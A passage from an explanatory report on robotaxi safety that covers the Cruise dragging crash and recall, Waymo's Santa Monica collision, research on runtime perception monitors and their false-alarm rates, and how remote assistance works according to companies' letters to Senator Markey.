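It is less certain that they would have drawn that conclusion. Cruise initially rated the crash as minor because its remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision", even though an operator had apparently seen the woman on the bonnet. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash, and the responders who arrived about six minutes later used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff not to move it. Koopman argues that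 a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and perhaps the first impact too.

### The recall and its limits

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve detection of people under or near a car. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and then recalled the software in all 950 units.

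Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as an unwanted pull-over that could follow a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision detection system and says that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The report does not explain how the update achieves this, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software became better at locating a person under the car or just less likely to move the car after an impact.

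The recall also does not mention that, in the seconds before the impact, the car accelerated towards an occupied crosswalk, did not respond to a collision in the next lane and lost track of the victim. These omissions matter because NHTSA had opened an investigation into Cruise cars and pedestrians, and had also identified two public reports of the cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise said this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024, Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

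### A car that stayed put in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked, struck her near its front-right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

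A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came. In San Francisco, the car moved before anyone could advise it, and no remote worker is known to have called for help.

Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The company also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Both figures come from Waymo, and the NTSB has not published an impact speed.

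The Santa Monica case shows that a driverless car can stop in a live lane after hitting someone and let a human decide what it does next, at least on a quiet street in daylight. It is much weaker evidence of whether a Waymo car would have done better than the Cruise car in the October 2023 crash. A car at 6 mph has about a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 18.6 mph, and the girl got up and walked away, so the software never had to detect a person under the car. The NTSB does not say whether the car was waiting for permission to move or had just chosen to stop in its lane.

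Cruise's software would also have kept the car in place if it had recognised a frontal collision. The two cars may therefore have differed less in their rules than in how well their software identified the type of collision. NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica collision covers the car's behaviour after the impact, so it could help show whether this is right.

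## Can a car tell that it is out of its depth?

When Cruise's software misclassified a collision, nothing in the car indicated a mistake. The recall corrected that error, but engineers can correct only errors they have found. A car would be safer if it could detect, while driving, that its model of the street had become unreliable. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, puts this first among five challenges for the industry.

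A runtime monitor checks, while the car drives, whether the car can rely on another component's output. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms.

### Why confidence is a poor warning

A classifier already produces a confidence score, so the cheapest monitor would simply watch for low scores. To produce them, a neural network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class on its list, and the softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities:

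$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the network gives a parked van raw scores of 6 for "vehicle", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "bicycle". The exponentials are about 403, 7.4 and 2.7, so "vehicle" gets 97.6% of their total. Now suppose a shop awning has fallen into the road. It resembles none of the classes, and the raw scores are −4, −8 and −9. "Vehicle" still gets 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same in both cases. The percentage measures how much better the winning class fits than its rivals, so it can be high even when every class fits badly.

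Training tends to inflate the percentage further, because the usual training objective favors ever larger gaps between the correct class's score and the others. Doubling the van's scores to 12, 4 and 2 raises "vehicle" to 99.96% without any new evidence. Engineers can recalibrate a network so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, but this holds only for data similar to the recalibration data.

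If the detector misses an object, there may be no confidence score for that object. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested confidence as a warning on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They took the highest confidence score in each lidar frame and treated a low value as a sign that the detector had missed something. The method ranked a frame with a miss as more suspicious than a frame without one only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than chance (50%). They think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which tends to raise the highest score.

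### Recognising unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the data a learned model was trained on. To detect such inputs, engineers choose a score for how familiar an input is, compute it for ordinary driving data, and set a threshold that, say, 95% of that data passes. While the car drives, a monitor flags any input that scores below the threshold.

Early methods used the highest softmax probability as the score, which has the weakness just described. Later methods use information that softmax discards. The energy score, for example, is based on $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is 6.0 for the van and −4.0 for the awning, so a threshold between those values separates them. Other methods compare the network's internal activations with those it produced on training data.

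These methods can catch objects and scenes that look strange to the network, but they do little when the software mishandles a familiar scene. The bus that Cruise's car hit in 2023 was recognisable as a bus, but the software misestimated the motion of its hidden front half. The methods may also flag something unfamiliar but harmless, such as a delivery van in a new colour. Yatbaz and colleagues scored each frame by its distance from the 50 most similar fault-free training frames, which worked only slightly better than chance. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the method had to flag 87.4% of the frames without one.

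Theory suggests that better algorithms will not remove the problem entirely. Fang (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and an extended version, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a learner that trains only on familiar data and then faces a mixture

$$D = (1-\pi)\,D_{\text{in}} + \pi\, D_{\text{out}}$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of familiar data, $D_{\text{out}}$ that of unfamiliar data, and $\pi$ the unknown share of unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best achievable error as the training set grows, whichever of the permitted distributions it faces.

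Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution is not learnable without restrictions on the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The proof uses the case where the two distributions overlap, so that the same input can come from either. For example, a dark patch in a camera image might be a shadow, which the training data includes, or an open manhole, which it doesn't. The best way to treat the patch depends on how often each occurs, and a learner that has never encountered open manholes cannot work that out.

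Ruling out overlap does not always help. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee about the limit of endless training data is of little practical use. The theory is more encouraging when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work in every setting, and that different settings need different algorithms.

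Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the theory is too pessimistic and that such detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker definition that does not require one amount of training data to suffice for every case. Detection is therefore learnable in more settings, but a car maker still cannot say in advance how much data the next strange object will require.

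### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. Training pushes the networks toward the same answers on familiar inputs, so they mostly agree there, but it doesn't constrain their answers on unfamiliar inputs, where they tend to diverge. Five networks might put the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 95%, 90%, 60%, 15% and 5%. The average is 53%, and the wide spread is a sign that the input may be unfamiliar. A car with only the first network would have acted on the 95% estimate.

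Running five networks takes about five times the computation, so engineers often use approximations, such as running one network several times with random parts switched off. Neither method detects an error that all the networks share. If none of them was trained on wet concrete, all five may classify it as road with high confidence. An ensemble of perception networks also does not test hand-written rules, such as Uber's rule that vehicles follow their lane.

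Frequent changes in how a car classifies an object can also be a sign of trouble. A monitor that treated such changes as a fault could justifiably have slowed Uber's car in Tempe.

### Conformal prediction

An ensemble does not determine how much disagreement should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing such a threshold so that the miss rate stays below a stated limit. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) use it to check a car's planned path before the car follows it.

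In its basic form, engineers first collect $n$ situations that they know to be unsafe and that the model has not trained on. For each one they compute a score $r = 1 - p(\text{unsafe})$, which is high when the model wrongly considers the situation safe. They sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate. In traffic, the monitor raises an alarm whenever $r \le \hat{q}$. With 99 unsafe examples and $\alpha = 10\%$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.97, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the model gives "unsafe" a probability of at least 3%.

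The method works with any model, even a poor one, which produces more false alarms rather than more misses. But the limit on misses holds only if new hazards come from the same population as the collected ones, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. A kind of hazard that the engineers never collected violates this condition. The limit is also an average over all hazards, so a monitor with a 10% miss rate could catch every braking car and miss every hanging cable, as long as cables made up less than a tenth of the hazards.

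Strict limits require many examples of unsafe situations. For $\alpha = 0.1\%$, engineers need at least 999, because with fewer the formula makes the threshold infinite and the alarm never stops.

Marques and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their monitor uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. It receives the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it and classifies the path as safe or unsafe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The test covered 15,321 frames, 2,489 of them unsafe, from scenarios that the researchers had kept out of the calibration data.

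Without calibration, the Qwen model flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 0.3% of the safe ones, while the Cosmos model flagged 39.1% and raised false alarms on 1.9%. The researchers then trained a small classifier on each model's internal state and calibrated it to a 90% target, giving more weight to past scenes that resembled the current one. Detection rose to 89.6% for Qwen and 88.4% for Cosmos, but false alarms rose to 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths.

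The method came close to its target, but about half of the safe paths triggered an alarm. The researchers concede that exchangeability might not hold in their data. All 30 scenarios came from three families (hard braking, pedestrians on the road, and walls), so the experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of hazard.

### Vision-language models as observers

Vision-language models are attractive because they are trained on far more than driving data. A conventional detector may mistake a stop sign printed on a billboard for a real one, or a pressurized fire hose for flat debris, whereas a model with general knowledge might interpret both correctly.

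Processing speed has been an obstacle. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose a model that runs alongside the main driving software, checks the scene once or twice a second, and triggers a fail-safe response when it finds a serious anomaly. They cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to about half a second on a high-end graphics processor. The compressed version of the model detected 47% of the damaged roads in still images, and 83% of its alarms were correct, but it detected only 10.6% on video. They consider half a second acceptable because this kind of anomaly develops over seconds. Floodwater and closed ramps fit that description, but the woman in the October 2023 crash landed in front of the Cruise car only 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

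*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group at New York University, describes a model that checks the car's behaviour as well as the scene. The model first processes 2.5 seconds of video ending before the car's decisive action and infers whether a driver should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this with what the car did. The videos came from a generative model because real examples are rare and staging dangerous ones is impractical.

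On 235 clips, the monitor caught 77.3% of the wrong reactions and raised a false alarm on 12.0% of the correct ones. When given the whole clip in one step, the same model caught only 53.6% of the wrong reactions, with a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. In a variant of the main test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as brake lights on a video billboard, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard.

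The undetected hazardous states of interest here are failures to react. With 40 clips, the true detection rate could plausibly be from a third to about 60%. The comparison rule is also lenient, since it accepts a car that continues at full speed where it should have slowed. The median check in this variant took 46.9 seconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels more than 500 metres. A monitor this slow could help engineers sort through recorded drives, but it could not prevent a crash.

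### Cross-checks between sensors

Cameras and lidar work on different physical principles, so one may detect what the other misses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recording which of 187,544 objects each found. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the rate at which both detectors would miss an object if their misses were independent.

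| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

These are research detectors using a fairly coarse lidar, and an object counted as missed if the detector placed it too inaccurately. A commercial robotaxi should do much better, so the trend with distance matters more than the exact percentages. The lidar found 72% of the objects that the camera missed within 10 metres, but only 24% of those beyond 50 metres. A cross-check is therefore most useful at close range, where the car has the least time to respond. At 25 mph, it covers 10 metres in 0.9 seconds.

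The type of object matters as well. The camera found and lidar missed 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because small objects return few laser points. A car that always trusted lidar over cameras would miss many of those cones.

The car also has to resolve disagreements between two sensors. If it brakes whenever either one reports an object, it will brake for reflections and other phantoms, but if it requires both to agree, it will discard correct detections. When both sensors miss an object, such as a thin cable, there is no disagreement to detect.

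### Predicting missed objects

In their main experiment, Yatbaz and colleagues look inside the detector for signs that it has missed something. For each lidar frame, their monitor records the activations in the early layers of the detection network and reduces each channel to five statistics, such as its mean and maximum. A second, very small network takes these statistics for four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability of a miss. Researchers train this second network on recordings in which people have marked every object, and they do not have to change the detector.

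The test set contained 6,019 frames of real driving. In 918 of them, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The monitor ranked a frame with a miss above a frame without one 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a version that used single frames. Its false-alarm rate depended on how many of the misses it had to catch:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor caught | Fault-free frames that it flagged |
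|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At 99%, every version tested flagged more than nine in ten fault-free frames, which makes the alarm almost meaningless. The paper presents the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safeguard in its own right. The second network needs less than a fifth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor. But the monitor does not identify which object the detector missed, so the planner could not use the alarm to avoid that object.

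Many of these misses would have been harmless. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades a miss by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid the object. In one nuScenes scene, a detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames, but a gentle lane change would have avoided it. Two other missed objects were on the opposite road. A monitor that raised an alarm only for misses that threatened the car's path could avoid many useless alarms, but it would have to estimate the position of an object the detector had not found.

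Brief misses also matter less than long ones. In a worked example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car's tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A monitor with an independent 50% chance of catching each of these 14 misses would fail on all of them only once in about 16,000 cases. But the misses probably share a cause, such as glare or an odd viewing angle, so a monitor that fails on the first frame is likely to fail on the next.

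### A simpler checker

Törngren and colleagues describe their safety supervisor as an extension of the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify more thoroughly. A monitor switches control to the simpler controller when the system approaches the edge of a region that the designers have calculated to be safe.

In a car, the main planner might propose a path every fraction of a second. The checker tests it against a few conditions, such as whether the space the car is about to enter is free and whether the car could stop before reaching the nearest obstacle. If the path fails, the checker starts a prepared safety manoeuvre instead. The checker can be simpler than the planner because it does not have to choose a route or interpret anyone's intentions.

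In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) describe a related design called a dependability cage. It calculates a zone around the vehicle that must be free of obstacles, monitors that zone continuously, and connects the vehicle to a control centre where a remote operator can intervene. They tested it in a laboratory and on a test track with a parcel delivery vehicle.

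An obstacle check of this kind does not need to classify anything, so it is less vulnerable to the confusion between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" that made Uber's software fail. The closest thing to evidence from a real crash is Volvo's simulation of how its own emergency braking, a simple system separate from Uber's software, would have performed in Tempe. The results were favourable, but the simulation was idealised.

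The checker can catch only hazards that its own sensors detect and its rules cover. If its sensors cannot pick up a cable, it will approve a path through the cable. In the Cruise crash, the woman stopping in the next lane would not have triggered a clear-zone rule, and a check of the road ahead would probably have found it clear while she lay under the car. Törngren and colleagues also warn that simpler, more defensive perception may produce false alarms that are hazardous themselves, for example if the car stops abruptly for a cloud of steam with traffic close behind.

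### How good a monitor has to be

A calculation with invented figures gives a sense of the performance required. Suppose a car meets 100 hazardous situations per million miles that its main software does not register, and one in ten of those that the monitor also misses causes harm. Without a monitor, that is 10 harms per million miles. If the target is 0.01, the monitor may miss only 0.1 situations per million miles. It therefore has to catch

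$$1 - \frac{0.1}{100} = 99.9\%$$

To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 independent hazardous situations without a miss. Adejumo and colleagues had data on 40 failures to react.

The false-alarm requirement is stricter still, because almost all driving is uneventful. At 25 mph, a million miles takes 40,000 hours, or 144 million seconds. With one check a second, a false-alarm probability of one in a million produces about 144 false alarms per million miles. A probability of one in ten thousand produces about 14,400, or one every 69 miles. At that rate, fewer than 1% of alarms would be genuine, even if the monitor caught all 100 hazards.

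The recent experiments are far from these levels:

| Monitor | Test material | Problems caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Real lidar frames | 90% | 64.2% |
| Marques and colleagues, Qwen | Simulated collisions | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Marques and colleagues, Cosmos | Simulated collisions | 88.4% | 44.5% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated video clips | 77.3% | 12.0% |

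The rows measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. False-alarm rates may also be lower on ordinary roads than in simulations built around dangerous scenarios, where even the safe frames can be close calls. But if the monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues ran once a second at the setting in the table, it would raise roughly 90 million false alarms per million miles, too many to fix by tuning alone.

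Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms somewhat, but whatever causes one, such as an unusual shopfront, is usually still there a second later. If false alarms were instead independent and occurred on 1% of checks, three in a row would occur only once in a million. Waiting for the third alarm also takes two seconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels 22 metres.

### When safeguards fail together

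Combining monitors appears to offer a way out. If two monitors each miss 1% of hazards and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.01%. But suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses are shared. The joint miss rate is then

$$0.1 \times 1\% + (0.9 \times 1\%)^2 \approx 0.11\%$$

which is about eleven times higher and just exceeds the 0.1% allowed in the earlier example. Almost all of it comes from the shared misses, so improving the rest of either monitor would hardly help.

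Common-cause failures in learned monitors often come from shared training data, much as those in ordinary machinery might come from a shared power supply. If two networks are trained on the same recordings, both miss out on the rare events those recordings lack. If the people who labeled the recordings overlooked thin cables, both networks learn to treat a cable as background. Buying the networks from different suppliers helps only if the suppliers' data differs.

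Misses can coincide even when two monitors have nothing in common, because some hazards are hard for any monitor to detect. Suppose one hazard in a hundred is hard, and each monitor misses 50% of hard hazards and 0.5% of easy ones, independently of the other within each group. Each monitor then misses about 1% of all hazards. Both miss the same hazard in about 0.25% of cases, 25 times the rate expected if their misses were independent across all hazards.

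The figures from Cao and colleagues fit this pattern. Within 10 metres, 5.2% of objects were missed by both the camera and lidar detectors, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. Grouping objects by distance accounts for only part of what makes them hard for both sensors to detect, since an object hidden behind a parked car is hard to detect at any range.

Törngren and colleagues aim for different algorithms in their two channels, but caution that aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program, because its benefit is very hard to quantify. A car maker that multiplies two monitors' miss rates assumes that the monitors miss hazards independently, and should have to show test results for both on the same hazards.

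### The case for imperfect monitors

A monitor can prevent most of the harm even if it catches well under 99.9% of the unregistered hazards. In the invented example, if the car responds safely to every alarm, a monitor that catches 90% of them reduces harms from 10 to 1 per million miles, which is still a hundred times the target rate.

Whether the monitor is worthwhile depends on how much harm its false alarms cause. At 14,400 false alarms per million miles, it does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 1,600 hurts someone. At 144 per million miles, the limit is one in 16. Hard braking in fast traffic might well exceed the one-in-1,600 limit, but easing off the accelerator would probably stay within it.

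A weak signal is therefore more useful if it triggers a mild response. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, suggest general rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Slowing gives the sensors more time and makes any collision less severe. Marques and colleagues similarly suggest a separate response for ambiguous cases, in which their monitor can rule out neither "safe" nor "unsafe". These cases made up 37.6% of frames with one model and 33.6% with the other, so even a mild response to them would make a taxi's journeys slow.

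The argument for imperfect monitors is sound as long as nobody treats them as proof that the car will notice when it needs help. But the monitors are easy to weaken. Uber delayed braking because it feared false alarms, and a robotaxi company has a similar incentive because needless requests take up staff time and delay passengers. Koopman warns that tracking how often cars ask for help works against safety if managers press for fewer requests. Raising the alarm threshold saves money the same day, but the additional missed hazards may take millions of miles to show up.

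## What do remote assistants do, and what can they not catch?

When a car does detect a problem, it can send a question to a person. Much of what outsiders know about that exchange comes from letters that seven American companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes on behalf of the driverless-truck company Aurora that a truck's safety "should not be affected" if nobody answers, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Most of the other companies say much the same.

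### A session at Waymo

In the standard example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a Waymo car reaches a construction site where the cones are set out in an odd pattern, and its software cannot tell which lane they close. The car sends a question to a pool of remote agents, and Waymo's system matches the question with a free agent certified for that type.

The agent sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car's software perceives, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent then answers the car's request, for instance by marking the left lane as closed. In harder cases the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. Other requests are much simpler, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean.

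The driving software keeps control throughout and can reject an agent's answer. In a video that Waymo cites in its letter to Markey, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to enter the same space. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its software resolves the vast majority of its questions before any agent replies. It also says that cars send some requests as an extra check, even when they could confidently proceed.

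According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They do not watch the cars between requests. A more experienced group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police officers and towing. The team also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said that nobody had used it outside training as of February 2026.

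### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox calls its remote workers "tacticians". They see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, see the car's next planned action, and can assess the scene or suggest a path. In its letter, Zoox says that its remote team "monitors" the fleet and that tacticians are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Zoox does not explain what the monitoring involves. A map of the fleet marking every stationary car would fit both statements, but it would reveal only cars that had already stopped, not one driving smoothly towards a hanging cable.

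Tesla gives its remote operators more control than either company does. They can send a car a new waypoint, reboot its systems or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort they can also drive it, which SAE classes as remote driving. Tesla presents this as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Tesla told Markey that an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and that the software then limits the car to 10 mph. An operator therefore could not take over a car travelling at 25 mph towards a pedestrian.

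Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests from cars and riders. They "do not connect to vehicles at will", because internal software assigns each connection. The companies therefore differ much more in what a remote human can do once connected than in what prompts the connection.

### What Markey asked and what the companies withheld

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to each of Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His staff followed up, and his office published the results on 31 March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report relies on what the companies chose to write, and nobody inspected their control rooms or logs.

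Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in two cities in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The other companies require American licences, although Motional exempts a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute, since the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules and that they never drive. The licence matters for the quality of an agent's answer, but it makes no difference to a hazard for which the car never requests help. The office also reported on communication delay and the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

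All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress. It also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to how well its cars drive, since most requests need no human answer. May Mobility said its rate changes continually and companies have no standard way to measure it, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality, and Tesla cited its competitive position. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and offered a private briefing. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University quoted in Futurism, thinks the companies keep quiet because the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

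The public figures give only a loose upper limit on how often Waymo's vehicles could be getting help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drives about 4 million miles in that time, or 340 miles per agent-hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents did nothing else, they could answer one request every 2.8 miles. If they spent a tenth of their time answering requests, they could answer one every 28 miles. Markey (2026) also cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he intervened around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020, though the two figures may cover different kinds of events.

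Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate. He wants the number of help requests, which would help to show how much human labour the service needs. It would reveal little about undetected hazards, because a car that never detected that it needed help would not request any. To learn about those hazards, regulators would need to know whether the car had requested help before each crash. Markey did ask about crashes to which remote assistance contributed "through advice, instruction, or operator override", but that wording covers crashes involving bad help and omits those in which the car never requested help.

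### Why a request cannot reach an undetected hazard

The main limitation of remote assistance follows from three premises:

1. A remote assistant becomes involved only when the car requests help.
2. The car requests help only when its software registers a problem.
3. In an undetected hazardous state, the software registers no problem.

If all three premises hold, a remote assistant cannot become involved in an undetected hazardous state, regardless of how skilled the assistants are, how many are on duty or how fast the connection is. The third premise is true by definition if "problem" means the hazard itself, but the other two are claims about how companies run their fleets, and both have exceptions.

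An agent might notice a hazard the car has not detected when the car requests help with something else. For example, an agent answering a question about cones might see a cable on the camera feed that is missing from the 3D drawing. Waymo's extra confirmation requests create more chances for this. But the hazard would have to be in view during the few seconds of a session, and the agent would have to look beyond the question. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, so they have a reason to answer quickly.

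Waymo's cars also alert remote staff after a suspected crash and ask an operator to confirm it. The alert comes too late to prevent the impact, but it could prevent further harm. It might have done so in San Francisco in October 2023 if the Cruise car had waited. Waymo told Markey in a letter that, on detecting a collision, its cars "pull over with or without this confirmation", which appears to be the same sequence that injured the woman under the Cruise car. Waymo does not explain in the letter how a car first rules out a person underneath. Its car in Santa Monica stayed stopped in its lane until an agent directed it to the roadside, so the actual rule may be more cautious than the letter suggests.

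Staff can use an alert from one car to protect another. After the first Waymo car hit the badly towed pickup in Phoenix, staff could in principle have kept the second car away from the pickup if they had understood the cause of the collision.

Passengers can also raise the alarm. Tesla's riders can call an operator, and AVSC, the industry consortium, recommends one or two emergency features in fleet vehicles. According to WardsAuto, one lets a passenger command a controlled stop, and the other lets a passenger call the fleet's staff, who can then reroute the car or have it pull over. This could work well for a slow hazard such as a flooded road ahead, but it cannot help when the car is empty. Nobody was on board the Cruise car in October 2023, the Waymo car that hit the utility pole, the one that drove into floodwater in San Antonio or the one in Santa Monica.

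Police officers and bystanders sometimes do the same job at the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who got into a Waymo car during the response to a shooting. While in contact with Waymo's staff, he took nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, which is fast enough to clear a road but far too slow to protect a pedestrian crossing it.

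The argument does not apply to remote supervisors, who may step in without being asked, or to people in a following car. Futurism, citing the news site Electrek, reported that Tesla appeared to have employees following its Austin robotaxis for the whole trip in January 2026, when chief executive Elon Musk said the cars were running without a safety monitor inside. A person in a following car can see a cable that the software has missed, but this requires a second car and a second driver.

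The earlier formula, with $d$ for detection and $r$ for resolution, can take in these exceptions. If people who need no request from the car resolve a share $e$ of the undetected hazardous states, the unresolved share is

$$d(1-r) + (1-d)(1-e)$$

With the same invented values as before ($d = 0.95$ and $r = 0.90$) and $e = 0.10$, it falls from 14.5% to 14%. Nobody has published a measurement of $e$. It is probably close to zero when the car is empty and the hazard develops within a second or two, and considerably higher when a passenger is on board and the hazard is a flood or a closed ramp.

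### Koopman's challenges and roles

The first of Koopman's five challenges is detecting unfamiliar situations. He suggests that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car "did not detect that it was time to ask" for help. He notes that cars from two companies have now driven into freshly poured concrete.

His other challenges start once the car has registered the problem. The car must respond safely and ask for help whenever help would reduce risk, even if this makes the company's efficiency figures look worse. The company needs enough staff to handle a surge of requests, such as during a power cut or an earthquake, and must give them enough time and information to understand the scene. It must also describe their role in safety honestly.

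For this last task, Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* replaces the choice between "driver" and "assistant" with six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely. He separates a supervisor from a decider by asking whether the person or the automation is supposed to notice the problem. The last column of the table below extends that test to all six roles.

| Role | What the person does | Who or what has to notice a problem |
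|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls steering, speed or both | The person |
| Supervisor | Watches the automation and intervenes unasked | The person |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | The car |
| Responder | Handles an open-ended incident, such as a crash or a stuck car | The car, a passenger or someone at the scene |
| Standby | Stays ready to take up another role | Whoever makes the call |
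| Maintainer | Charges, inspects, calibrates and repairs the vehicle | The person, or a diagnostic warning |

Waymo's ordinary agents are deciders during a session and standby staff between sessions, and the members of its Event Response Team are responders. Waymo says nobody acts as a remote supervisor. A Tesla remote assistant can switch from decider to operator, within the 10 mph limit. A maintainer, such as a depot technician, may find a lidar that a knock has pushed out of line, which the car may never detect. Such checks happen between trips and find only hazards that come from the vehicle.

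### Availability or safety?

The industry's position is based on the best practice that AVSC issued in 2023. Aurora says it "led the charge" to create the definitions, so the guidance comes from the companies that follow it. Koopman quotes its statement that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the driving task. AutoVision News explains that, under the guidance, assistance improves availability, the share of time the car can continue its trip, and assistants are not supposed to notice danger and intervene.

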